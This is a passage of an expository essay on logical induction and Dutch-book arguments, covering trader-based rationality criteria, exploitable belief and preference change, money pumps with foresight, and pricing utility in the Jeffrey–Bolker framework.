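The next constraint concerns foreseeable change. Suppose an agent prices φ at 0.6 today but expects tomorrow's price, q, to be 0.5 on average. A bookie sells the agent a share of φ for 0.6 and buys from it, for 0.5, a certificate that pays q tomorrow. The next day he collects q on the certificate and spends it to buy the share back, so he makes 0.1 whatever q is.

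A market can price claims about its own future prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in a logical inductor the gap closes:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0.

Here φ₁, φ₂, … is any efficiently computable list of sentences, f(n) is a later day that the market can compute by the time it arrives, and Eₙ is the expectation implied by day n's prices for claims such as "the later price is above 0.3". The theorem, known as "no expected net update", doesn't limit how far a price may move. For example, a price of 0.5 satisfies it if today's prices imply a 50% chance that tomorrow's price will be 0.9 and a 50% chance that it will be 0.1.

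Bayes' rule, too, need only hold on average. If an agent gives A a probability of 0.8 conditional on E, it may move to 0.9 or 0.7 after learning E, as long as it expected to move to 0.8 on average. Demski gives this as a rule for radical probabilists, but warns that its exact conditions depend on how one formalizes radical probabilism.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this with a blurred threshold. For example, if a bet on φ is called off unless φ's later price is above roughly 0.7, then in the long run the market values the bet as though φ had a probability of at least about 0.7. This is weaker than the most natural statement, which is that today's probability for φ is y on the supposition that tomorrow's price for φ is exactly y. That statement fails for some sentences about their own prices. Let χ be true exactly when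 its price tomorrow is below 0.5. On the supposition that the price will be exactly 0.5, χ is certainly false, so its probability should be 0, not 0.5.

Christensen describes a man who has taken a drug that will convince him he can fly. He has no reason to trust his later opinion, and the theorem doesn't imply that he should. It covers the sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … as the mathematics defines it, and a belief that a drug puts in place of P₄ is not part of that sequence. Demski makes the same point about a computer hit by a cosmic ray. The inductor trusts the output of its own reasoning, which may differ from what the machine prints tomorrow. It also need not trust another inductor, even one that has run for far longer, on questions that no proof or observation will settle.

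The distinction is sound, but it assumes that something already specifies which process is the agent's own. An inductor's algorithm specifies this, but people have no such specification, and Demski admits that we often can't tell a good continuation of our thinking from a disruption of it.

The criterion also keeps the limiting price of φ above 0 if the theory does not refute φ, and below 1 if the theory does not prove φ. To see why, suppose φ is never refuted but its price falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 in total, yet in the worlds where φ is true its shares are worth 1, then 2, then 3, without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the guaranteed minimum for the limiting price depends on the complexity of φ, and is higher for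 a sentence that a short program can write out than for one that needs a long program.

By the last theorem, if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both meet the criterion or neither does. If a trader exploits one market, a modified version of that trader can exploit the other by making no trades on the days when the prices differ. Skipping those days changes its winnings by a limited amount. If its later orders depend on the first market's prices from those days, it can look them up in a stored table.

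These results mean that no single revision can violate the criterion. A market can move the price of Goldbach's conjecture from 0.9 to 0.1 on day 1,000 and back again on day 1,001 for no reason. It violates the criterion only if it makes an endless pattern of mistakes that some efficient trader can profit from. The pattern can span many sentences. If claims priced at 0.8 keep coming true nine times in ten, a trader who buys them gains about 0.1 per share on average, so the market has to correct its calibration in the long run.

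### A Bayesian who never settles

The criterion applies to an agent's whole history of beliefs, so an agent can fail it even when every step obeys Bayes' rule. In Demski's example, an agent believes that a coin is weighted. One hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3 and the other at 2/3, and the agent begins with a probability of 1/2 for each. The coin is actually fair.

Each head doubles the odds of "weighted to heads" and each tail halves them. If heads are ahead of tails by d, the odds are 2ᵈ to 1 and the probability is 2ᵈ/(1 + 2ᵈ). With a fair coin, d is a random walk, which returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1. Each time it does, the agent's probability returns to 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. The walk also eventually reaches every lead, however large, for both heads and tails. When heads are 10 ahead, the agent is more than 99.9% sure of one false hypothesis,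 and later it is just as sure of the other.

A trader can buy a share in "weighted to heads" at 1/3 and sell it at 2/3.

| Toss | Heads minus tails | Price of "weighted to heads" | Trade | Trader's cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | −1 | 1/3 | buys 1 | −1/3 |
| Heads | 0 | 1/2 | none | −1/3 |
| Heads | +1 | 2/3 | sells 1 | +1/3 |
| Tails | 0 | 1/2 | none | +1/3 |
| Tails | −1 | 1/3 | buys 1 | 0 |
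| Heads | 0 | 1/2 | none | 0 |
| Heads | +1 | 2/3 | sells 1 | +2/3 |

Each upward swing earns 1/3, and the trader never risks more than the 1/3 it paid for its first share. The swings become rarer as the walk moves further from 0. The trader can expect about 20 round trips and a profit of between 6 and 7 in 10,000 tosses, and about 200 round trips and a profit of about 66 in a million. The profit grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, but it is unbounded, so the trader exploits the agent.

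This is not a classical Dutch book, because the agent considers each purchase a fair gamble. When the price is 1/3, the agent gives the trader an even chance of ever being able to sell at 2/3. The trader stands to gain 1/3 if the price gets there and to lose 1/3 if it falls towards 0 for good. But a long run of successes is very unlikely by the agent's own probabilities, which put the chance of ever seeing 20 complete round trips at about 1 in 730 billion. Yet after seeing them, the agent carries on exactly as before, because both of its hypotheses are wrong and it has no others.

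Demski writes the rest of the argument as a dialogue. The dogmatic probabilist replies that he gave the fair coin a probability of zero, and doesn't care how his method performs in a world he is certain he isn't in. His opponent, speaking for Jeffrey, answers that the real world is never among an agent's hypotheses, because it is too big to fit inside the agent. Two perfect predictors playing rock-paper-scissors could not both foresee each other's moves. The dogmatist then proposes better priors, such as Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) and works for a coin of any fixed bias. His opponent responds with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. Laplace's estimate is 0.86 after the first run, 0.19 after the second and 0.83 after the third, and it swings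 between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever.

If each toss became known as it landed, a trader who always bet that the next toss would repeat the last would lose once per run and win the rest. A market that meets the criterion would have to adjust its prices to reflect the runs, even if its starting assumptions did not include them.

Demski allows that some Bayesian prior might avoid this failure by guaranteeing convergence across a wide range of worlds, though he suspects that any such prior would be either uncomputable or very poor at prediction. The comparison does count against his description of radical probabilism as a pure generalization of Bayesianism, because every Bayesian would then pass its test. After a critic pointed out the contradiction, Demski settled for "mostly a generalization". The trader standard permits single changes of belief that Bayes' rule forbids, but it is stricter about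 how beliefs behave in the long run.

### Finite losses and slow lessons

One good reason for the criterion to tolerate single revisions is Jeffrey's, that a bookie can't foresee a genuine change of mind. But the criterion also tolerates them because of the theorem about finitely many altered days, which doesn't depend on Jeffrey's point. The theorem applies equally to an agent that kept announcing a bad updating plan and losing to Lewis's bookie, provided that the agent eventually stopped. So a revision's compatibility with the criterion is no evidence that the revision was reasonable.

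The problem is worse for any reasoner with a finite life, because the criterion cannot show that a finite record of opinions is irrational. Someone who lives for 30,000 days can hold any opinions on each day and still match the start of some infinite sequence that meets the criterion.

Defenders can point to theorems about how promptly an inductor learns. Suppose an efficient program writes out one theorem a day, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and each takes far longer to prove than the one before. Garrabrant and colleagues show that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, so from some day on, the market gives each theorem a high probability on the day it appears, however far off its proof is. They compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing new ones before he can verify them.

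But the theorem does not specify when that day comes, and the trader in the proof sketch shows how late it could be. It buys a share of φₐ on day a if the price is below, say, 0.9, then waits for the proof to arrive before buying again. Suppose the proofs of φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on arrive on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. A trader that buys φ₂ on day 2 collects on day 10. It then buys φ₁₀, whose proof arrives on day 1,000,000,000. If it buys that day's theorem, it collects its third profit on a day whose number has a billion digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader to keep the proof simple and that a cleverer one would exploit the market faster, but they acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor. A reasoner that meets the criterion can't miss an efficiently recognizable pattern forever, but the guarantee doesn't establish whether any given reasoner has been slow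 to recognize one.

### Prices that never move

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, suggests that the criterion is also too strict in one respect. According to this result, a market with the same prices every day always fails the criterion, however good those prices are.

The proof uses a branching tree of sentences that the deductive process never settles. They can be read as claims about an endless string of 0s and 1s. The first level has two sentences, "the string begins with 0" and "the string begins with 1". The second has four, one for each pair of opening digits, and level m has 2ᵐ. Exactly one sentence on each level is true, so the prices on a level must add up to 1, since otherwise a trader could profit. At least one sentence on level m therefore has a price of 2⁻ᵐ or less.

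The trader goes through the tree one sentence a day. Each day it sells what it holds and spends 1 on the next sentence. Since prices never change, it always gets its 1 back, so it can never be down by more than 1. On level 10 it reaches a sentence priced at 1/1,024 or less. It buys at least 1,024 shares and would be at least 1,023 ahead if that sentence were true. On level 20 the possible gain is over a million. These possible gains can even occur in a single world, the one reached by following the cheaper branch at every fork. Since the trader's possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded, it exploits the market.

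The limiting prices of a logical inductor are a constant distribution. An agent that could skip to the end of its reasoning and quote those prices every day would fail the criterion, even though a logical inductor satisfies it while approaching the same prices gradually. The trader that exploits constant prices relies on selling at the price it paid, which it can't count on with a logical inductor, whose prices are still changing.

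Diffractor concluded that the criterion constrains how prices approach their limit more than where they end up, and proposed two ways to weaken it. One is to ignore gains that are unlimited only in a set of worlds with zero total weight under some suitable measure. The other is to require the trader's holdings in some world to grow towards infinity, whereas in the proof they sit at −1 on most days and only occasionally spike. A commenter on the post sketched an argument that the second proposal fails. The trader could buy a series of ever longer conjunctions, spending 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and choose each so that its price is no more than the amount spent on it. It would then hold at least one share of each, for a total outlay of at most 1. If all the conjunctions were true together, its holdings would grow steadily without limit.

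Demski called the result puzzling but far from damning, since an inductor comes to trust its future opinions over its present ones, as one would expect of a reasoner making progress. He also described unpublished work, in which Sam Eisenstat did most of the proof, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can meet. As he recalled the theorem, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. The two criteria would then differ only for methods tailored to a particular process, which amounts to knowing the answers in advance. If that is right, the choice between them matters little, but Demski had not written up the proof when someone later asked him about it.

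### Which traders count

Each of these guarantees depends on testing the market only against traders that run in polynomial time, and widening that class can change the prices substantially. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample that starts with any logical inductor and a list of sentences, one per day. Each sentence is true exactly when that inductor prices it below 1/2 on its day, and the inductor ends up pricing these sentences near 1/2. One can then build a second inductor that still meets the criterion but also admits traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices. Those traders can work out which sentences are true, so the second inductor prices each of them close to 0 or 1.

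Two bodies of opinion can each be acceptable while their average is exploitable. Averaging these two gives prices near 3/4 for the true sentences and near 1/4 for the false ones, so a trader who buys when the price is above 1/2 and sells when it is below gains about 1/4 each time.

The choice of traders matters less if we allow for differences in timing. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if polynomial-time traders cannot exploit a market, exponential-time traders cannot exploit it either when we read its prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth reading on day 2 to the power 2ⁿ. By the nth reading, a polynomial-time trader has had as much time to compute as an exponential-time trader is allowed on day n. So requiring a market to hold up against more powerful traders is partly a requirement that the same learning happen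 sooner.

The choice of polynomial time as the boundary of what a reasoner ought to know still needs justifying. One critic argued to Demski that we think polynomial-time patterns are a fair demand because the logical induction algorithm can learn them. A fair bookie may use only what the agent could have known, so someone has to find out what limited reasoners can realistically know before applying that rule to them. The critic concluded that the Dutch book adds nothing, and that researchers could have studied what is realistically knowable without mentioning bookies.

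Demski answered that the criterion came first and was the hard part, and that the algorithm followed soon after from trying to avoid the bets. He also argued that convergence, calibration, self-trust and the algorithm's other virtues all follow from the criterion, and would be a disorganized list without it. He acknowledged that many philosophers now prefer to justify rules of belief by the pursuit of accuracy and regard Dutch books as too pragmatic.

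Demski makes a good case that the betting test is fruitful. His defense of the choice of bookies is weaker, since Garrabrant and colleagues themselves picked polynomial time partly for convenience. The critic accepted that Demski knew the history better, but kept a narrower complaint that theories which take for granted what an agent could have known assume something no easier to provide than what they set out to provide.

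## When a change of preference can be exploited

If a reasoner's probability for a claim keeps swinging, a trader can profit by buying bets on it at 0.4 and selling them at 0.6. A dealer can try the same with a stamp collector whose tastes keep swinging. Whether the dealer's profit counts against the collector's rationality depends on why she trades one stamp for another. She may have learned something about the stamps or herself, or her circumstances may have changed, but none of these is a change of preference in the strict sense.

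### Four reasons to switch

Jeffrey proposed a model in 1977 that separates learning from preference change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an agent assigns a utility to every possible world, and the value of an option is the average utility of the worlds where the agent takes it, weighted by their probabilities. Learning changes only the probabilities, while a preference change alters the utilities. Suppose a trip to Florida is worth 10 in sunshine and 0 in a hurricane, and staying home is worth 6. At an 80% chance of sunshine, the trip is worth 8, so the agent prefers to go. If the chance falls to 50%, the trip is worth 5 and she prefers to stay, although she ranks every fully described outcome as before.

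A taste that depends on circumstances is also compatible with fixed utilities. Someone who wants soup on cold days and salad on hot ones has a single ranking of combinations of dish and weather, which stays the same when the weather changes.

It is harder to tell a new preference from one the agent always had but has only now discovered. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe someone who prefers fish to soup until she eats a soup flavoured with turmeric, a spice she had never heard of. Afterwards she prefers soup to fish whenever turmeric is available. They count this as a change in what she wants for its own sake, but grant that it could be explained by her discovery of a new possibility. One could also say that she always had a taste for turmeric and didn't know it, and her choices at dinner fit both this description and theirs.

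Their example of a smoker is clearer. She decides that a peaceful and healthy life matters more to her than smoking, and quits while still craving cigarettes. After some months, the craving has turned into an aversion. Her taste has changed, though she has learned nothing new in that time.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's underlying preferences are stable, and that changes in prices and income can account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising. If they were right, there would be no preference change left to explain. In their book *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli take the opposite view, that what people want sometimes changes fundamentally, as when a child who wanted to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accounting.

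A change can also leave the agent incoherent at a single time. If a listener ranks Bowie above Britney and Britney above the Bee Gees, and then reverses only her ranking of Bowie and the Bee Gees, her preferences form a cycle. The ordinary money pump then works on her without any further change. Agents whose preferences are coherent every day but differ from one day to the next are a harder case.

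### Two collectors and one dealer

Two collectors each own stamp B. Each will pay one cent to swap B for stamp A, or A for B, whenever she prefers the stamp she doesn't have. One prefers A for the first 50 days and B after that. The other prefers A on odd days and B on even days. A dealer offers both of them the swap every day.

| | Changes once | Reverses daily |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps in 100 days | 2 (days 1 and 51) | 100 |
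| Paid after 100 days | 2 cents | 100 cents |
| Stamp held on day 100 | B | B |
| Paid after 1,000 days | 2 cents | 1,000 cents |

Both collectors end up with the stamp they started with and less money. If the collector who changes once had started with A, she would have paid only one cent, on day 51, and kept a stamp she likes better.

The dealer can get this result without predicting anything, by posting a standing offer to give either stamp in return for the other plus a cent. If both stamps fetch the same price elsewhere, he runs no risk. He is like the trader whose program contains the levels 0.4 and 0.6, and unlike the bookie who has to know on Monday which way Tuesday's price will move.

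Foreknowledge matters if the dealer must fix his offers in advance. To collect both cents from the first collector, he has to know roughly when her preference will change. If he schedules his offer of B for day 40, she will turn it down. For the second collector, he needs to know only that she reverses her preference daily and which stamp she prefers today. However much he knows, he can get at most 2 cents from the first collector at this price, because she has only two occasions to swap, while his income from the second has no limit.

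### The argument from the pump

The argument that a changeable agent is irrational runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers A to B at some times and B to A at others, and will pay at each time for the one it then prefers.
2. An exploiter can foresee the changes and plan trades around them.
3. The agent cannot foresee them.
4. The agent chooses myopically, judging each trade as if no other trade would follow.
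5. The result is a loss by the standards of some self whose verdict counts.
6. An agent open to such a loss has irrational preferences.

If the exploiter foresees the change and the agent doesn't, the exploiter wins because he is better informed. Gustafsson rules out such pumps, as does Rabinowicz in *Money Pump with Foresight*. The argument is fairer if neither foresees any change and the dealer leaves his offer open. Then the collector who changes once has no warning and makes no avoidable mistake. But by day 20, the collector who reverses daily has paid 20 cents and has a record of 19 reversals to warn her. If she still treats each new preference as permanent, she is failing to learn. Demski's Bayesian has the same fault when she keeps swinging between two false hypotheses about a fair coin.

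Her mistake, though, is about her future tastes. She could correct it and still keep reversing her preferences, so the argument succeeds only if she would lose money even when she foresees each reversal.

### Looking ahead

Robert Strotz studied this problem in the 1950s. He considered a person who plans how to spend his money over time and later wants to depart from the plan. Such a person can bind himself in advance or choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. In the 1970s, Peter Hammond gave the example of a potential addict whose first choice is to try a drug and then stop, whose second is never to try it, and whose last is to become addicted. Once he has tried it, he will prefer to keep taking it. A naive chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated chooser foresees this and abstains.

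Suppose the daily reverser cares only about which stamp she keeps for good after day 100. On that day she will prefer B and will pay a cent for it if she doesn't have it. If she bought A on day 99, she would only have to buy B back a day later. She therefore refuses to buy A on day 99 and, by the same reasoning, refuses on every earlier day, so she keeps B and pays nothing.

The collector with cyclic preferences can escape the standard pump by refusing a swap halfway, but Rabinowicz showed that foresight doesn't protect her from a persistent dealer. If she refuses an offer, this dealer repeats it, up to three offers in all. She will accept the last offer whatever it is, because nothing follows it. Looking ahead from the first offer, she sees that accepting leads to three swaps and stamp A for 30 cents, while refusing leads to two swaps and stamp B for 20 cents. She prefers A to B by more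 than the extra 10 cents, so she accepts all three offers and pays 30 cents for the stamp she already had.

This pump works because one more swap always gets her a stamp she likes better. But the daily reverser ends up with B whatever she does before day 100, so an extra swap only costs her money. If she can look ahead, even a persistent dealer gets no money from her.

He can still sell her protection against her own later choice. Suppose the collector who changes once holds A on day 50 and cares about which stamp she will own permanently. She knows that tomorrow someone will offer her B for A at no charge and that she will accept. Today she would pay a cent for a case that can never be opened, and so pay for a stamp she could have kept for free. The upfront pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* has the same outcome, but there Gustafsson could blame the agent's cyclic preferences at that moment,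 whereas this collector's preferences are coherent both today and tomorrow. She pays the cent as a precaution, which is no more irrational than paying for a lock.

Rabinowicz also shows that a persistent bookie can defeat foresight when beliefs are going to change. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1/5 chance that tomorrow she will give a claim H a probability of 1/2, and she now gives H a probability of 3/4 on the supposition that this happens. The bookie sells her two bets that are fair by her present lights:

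- a bet that the shift will happen, which costs 1 and pays 5;
- a bet on H, which costs 15 and pays 20, with a full refund if the shift doesn't happen.

If there is no shift, she loses 1. If there is one, she gains 4 on the first bet but loses 5 on the second, which she sells back for 10, so she still loses 1 overall. Refusing today's bets doesn't help if the bookie will make tomorrow's offer regardless. She will sell him a bet on H for 10 tomorrow whether or not she buys one today, and a small bonus makes each of today's bets worth taking on its own.

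She may have good reason to expect the shift and distrust it, for instance if someone is about to brainwash her. Rabinowicz concludes that exploitability doesn't prove irrationality by itself. He means this conclusion to apply to cyclic preferences, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, because an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect them to get worse. The comparison fits changing preferences better, since an agent may well foresee a change in her tastes and disapprove of it.

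Edward McClennen's remedy is resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, and adopting the plan changes how she ranks the later options. If the cyclic collector planned to stop at stamp B, she would prefer to keep B when the dealer offered her A. Rabinowicz accepts that this would save her money, but he denies that rationality requires such self-control, which he regards as a useful ability that people have in varying degrees. When she decides what to do now, the collector has to take into account whether she can control her later choices.

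### The nobleman and his wife

Resolute choice is most doubtful when the agent no longer holds the values behind the plan. Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it.

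The young man foresees the change and takes precautions, so he is neither ignorant nor myopic. Suppose he pays a lawyer to draw up the document, and the older man persuades his wife and pays the same lawyer to cancel it. The family keeps the land but has paid two fees. Both men would rather have kept the land without paying, so both would count this as a loss. The daily reverser's hundred cents are a similar loss if all that matters is which stamp she ends up with. But the young man could have been sure of avoiding his loss only by not trying to help the peasants, and when he signed he had a fair hope of succeeding. If his wife keeps her promise, the peasants get the land, and only the older man counts the result as a loss.

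One could say that only an agent's current desires count when it chooses, which favours the young man when he is choosing and the older man when he is. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* describes a split among philosophers who derive reasons from desires. Some hold that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons, while others include future ones. Parfit objected that such theories cannot explain why a future reason should have any authority now. Desires about desires don't settle the matter either, because the young man wants to keep wanting reform, but the older man may be glad that he stopped.

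Two cases by Wolfgang Spohn, which Cadilhac and colleagues discuss, suggest that no general rule could favour the earlier or the later self. In one, a person is excited about a holiday and can book it tonight or sleep on it. If he sleeps on it, there is a 50% chance that by morning he will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, a shopper believes that the goods in a market are never worth what the hawkers ask, and he can ignore the hawkers or listen to them. If he listens, there is a 50% chance that they will talk him into buying. Most people would advise the first man to wait and the second not to listen, so they trust the later self in the first case and the earlier self in the second. Yet the two decision trees have the same shape, probabilities and payoffs. Cadilhac and colleagues separate the cases by adding a preference for being an agent who doesn't act on impulse. That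 is plausible, but a dealer who sees only the sequence of trades could not tell that the agent has this preference.

### Trusting one's future desires

A logical inductor trusts its own later prices. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a counterpart for desires. His starting point is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and he calls the resulting principle Desire Reflection. If D₁(A) is how desirable A is to the agent now and D₂(A) how desirable it will be later, the principle requires that

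D₁(A) = E₁[D₂(A)],

where E₁ is the agent's present expectation. This has the same form as the theorem that a logical inductor's prices have no expected net update.

The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste. In the published version, *No Regrets* (2008), Arntzenius accepts that someone may like bananas better today and know she will like oranges better tomorrow. He rules out her wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. Only the second pattern can be exploited. If she has an orange set aside for tomorrow's lunch, a dealer can charge her a cent today to swap it for a banana and another cent in the morning to swap it back.

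This matters for the daily reverser too. If she wants the stamps to look at, her preference for A on odd days need not conflict with her preference for B on even days. If she had never traded, she would have had her favourite stamp on 50 of the 100 days. Trading gave her 50 more such days at 2 cents each, so she was no more exploited than a commuter who pays to go to work and pays again to come home. She loses money for nothing only if she disagrees with herself about the same thing from one day to the next.

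Desire Reflection has problems too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a counterexample to Arntzenius's formula in a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.0001 chance of the prize. Buying is worth $499 to her and not buying about 10 cents. Later she forgets what she did and learns only whether she won. Either way she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, since she would then be a dollar richer. If she is confident now that she will buy, she expects the later desirability of not buying to average about $500, far above the 10 cents she gives it today. This violates the formula, even though her decision to buy is plainly sensible. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, also disagrees with Arntzenius about how much potential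 regrets matter.

Schwarz defends a different version, D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x, which means that A should be worth x to the agent now on the supposition that it will be worth x to her later. Mary satisfies this principle. If not buying will later be worth $1,000 to her, she has won, and winning without a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her. But Schwarz accepts the principle only for changes that respond to evidence, not for those caused by a knock on the head. Without this restriction, the young nobleman would have to adopt today whatever values he expects to hold at fifty. The restriction lets Schwarz derive the principle from the matching principle for beliefs, but it also means that the principle doesn't cover changes that no evidence explains, such as the smoker's new aversion.

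### What would settle a preference

It makes sense to defer to one's later beliefs because they will usually rest on more proofs and observations. But no proof or observation would obviously settle a bet that A is the better stamp for the collector. She could wait and see which stamp she prefers next year, but settling the bet that way would assume that she should defer to her later preference, which is the point in question.

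Philosophers call the underlying difference between beliefs and desires "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a mismatch counts against the belief. We want the world to fit our desires, so the fact that peasants don't own the land is no evidence that the young nobleman is wrong to want them to own it. David Hume's followers infer that a preference is open to rational criticism only if it is inconsistent with other preferences or depends on a false belief.

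According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she expects it to be good. If the thesis is true, the truth about what is good would settle her preferences as well as her beliefs. Many philosophers think David Lewis proved the thesis inconsistent with Bayesian decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that his proof relied on a condition that is itself inconsistent with the standard formulation of the theory he was using, but the paper still refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. Even if some other version survives, a trader would need a process that reveals what is good, as proofs reveal what is true, and the thesis doesn't provide one.

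The lack of settlement matters less for some trades than for others. The trader who buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 never needs a settlement, and neither does the dealer who swaps A for B and back again, as long as his customer keeps valuing money. But if the price of a true sentence is stuck at 0.1, traders can correct it only because they will eventually be paid when the sentence is proved. If a collector permanently prefers the wrong stamp, supposing such a preference can be wrong, no payout will ever reward the dealer who bet against her.

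### One agent or several

The pump argument also assumes that the same person makes the first and last trades. Contributors to the LessWrong forum disputed whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms share this assumption, in the comments on Anna Salamon's post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*. She argued that applying the theorem to real minds requires independence and also a mind that keeps control of itself without using resources to do so, gets no outside benefit from changing how it thinks, cares about outcomes and not about how it decides, and can refer reliably to the things it wants. Habryka replied that, of these, the axioms rely only on independence. Salamon answered that the axioms concern an agent with preferences over lotteries, which she found hard to interpret without a persisting mind that has those preferences. Another contributor thought that without such a mind there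 would be nothing to call rational or irrational.

One reply on Habryka's side reduced the issue to the question "can you be dutch booked?" The researcher Steven Byrnes considered this test circular. An agent that cares only about the state of the world in the distant future has reason to avoid being Dutch booked, but one that also cares about other things can admit that its behaviour is exploitable and still prefer it.

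Habryka is right about the mathematics. Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence are conditions on a preference ranking at one time, so an agent that exists for only a minute can satisfy them. But Salamon's point holds for the usual defence of the axioms, which is that an agent who violates them can be money-pumped. A money pump takes several trades, and it counts against an agent only if that same agent bears the whole loss.

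Rabinowicz shows what happens otherwise with a married couple who share their assets and make decisions separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A dealer trades her y for x, then trades him z for y, then trades her x for z, charging a small payment each time. The couple end up with what they started with, minus the payments, though neither has cyclic preferences and both may have known what the dealer was doing. Rabinowicz thinks they should coordinate, but he doesn't call either of them irrational, and he sees no essential difference between the couple and one person at different times.

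## Utility as a quantity that traders price

A dealer can bet against a collector's taste only if some event will pay him when he is right. Demski proposes a share that pays the agent's utility, whatever that turns out to be, so that its price is the utility the agent currently expects. The agent's expected utility could then change from day to day, as the price of a mathematical conjecture does, and traders would penalize only the changes they could exploit. Demski came to this idea through an argument about what utility is, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020).

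### Values without complete worlds

The essay attacks a view that Demski calls reductive utility, which combines three claims:

- A possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, down to the last particle.
- A rational agent's preferences amount to a function that gives each world a number.
- Some program can compute that function.

On this view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in a list of particle positions. The agent also can't be unsure how good a world is once it knows every physical fact about it, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones. The claim about computing the utility function seems harmless, because it is hard to see how an agent could use a function it can't compute.

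However, people often choose without evaluating the final outcome. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a general who can't calculate his chance of winning a war from everything he knows, but can still tell that some moves are likely to raise it. Demski replied that a defender of computable utility could ask how the general learned to recognize a good move. If he learned it from results, he must have been able to evaluate some finished wars.

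Demski's alternative comes from Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. It starts from events, meaning anything the agent can think about, such as "it rains", "the chair is broken" or "I take the train". The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", and it gives each event a probability and a value. A world would be an event detailed enough to settle every question, but the theory's axioms assume that there are no worlds, so the agent can always add more detail to an event.

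Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compare this with Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. Savage separates states of the world from consequences and treats every function from states to consequences as an act. His agent therefore has to rank an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if she is sure that nothing she does could have those effects. She also can't assign a probability to her own choice, because her acts are not among the states. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent values only events she considers possible, and "I take the train" can be one of them.

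### The averaging formula

The values must satisfy a condition called averaging. If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them, as Bolker (1998) put it in *The Logic of Decision*, a symposium talk. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. Visiting one or the other should appeal to her less than being sure of visiting the first and more than being sure of visiting the Getty.

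In numbers, the value of an event E is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities:

U(E) = [P(E and A) · U(E and A) + P(E and not A) · U(E and not A)] / P(E).

A believer in reductive utility derives this formula from the utilities of the worlds in E. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the agent values E and its parts directly, and the formula is a test of whether those values are consistent.

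Suppose the museum-goer measures utility on a scale from 0 to 1. She values a visit to the Jurassic museum at 0.9 and a visit to the Getty at 0.5. If she visits one of them, she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that it will be the Jurassic. The formula then gives a value of 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.6 for visiting one or the other, but she values it at 0.7.

To profit from this mistake, a trader needs conditional bets, which are cancelled and refunded unless some condition holds. He sells her a utility share at 0.7, conditional on her visiting one of the museums. He buys a utility share from her at 0.9, conditional on her visiting the Jurassic, and another at 0.5, conditional on her visiting the Getty. He also buys 0.4 of a share in "she visits the Jurassic" at 0.25 per share, conditional on her visiting one of the two. In the table, U is her actual utility.

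| Trader's net result | Jurassic | Getty | Stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells utility share at 0.7 | 0.7 − U | 0.7 − U | 0 |
| Buys utility share at 0.9 | U − 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys utility share at 0.5 | 0 | U − 0.5 | 0 |
| Buys 0.4 of a share in "Jurassic" | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The trader makes 0.1 if she visits either museum and loses nothing if she stays home. If she prices "I stay home" at 0.2, he can spend 0.02 on a tenth of a share in it and make a sure profit of 0.08. If she had valued the visit at 0.5 instead of 0.7, he could have reversed every deal and made the same profit.

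U cancels out of every total, so the trader doesn't need to know how much she will enjoy herself, and nobody has to measure it. Similarly, the trader who bought φ and sold "not not φ" didn't need to know whether φ was true.

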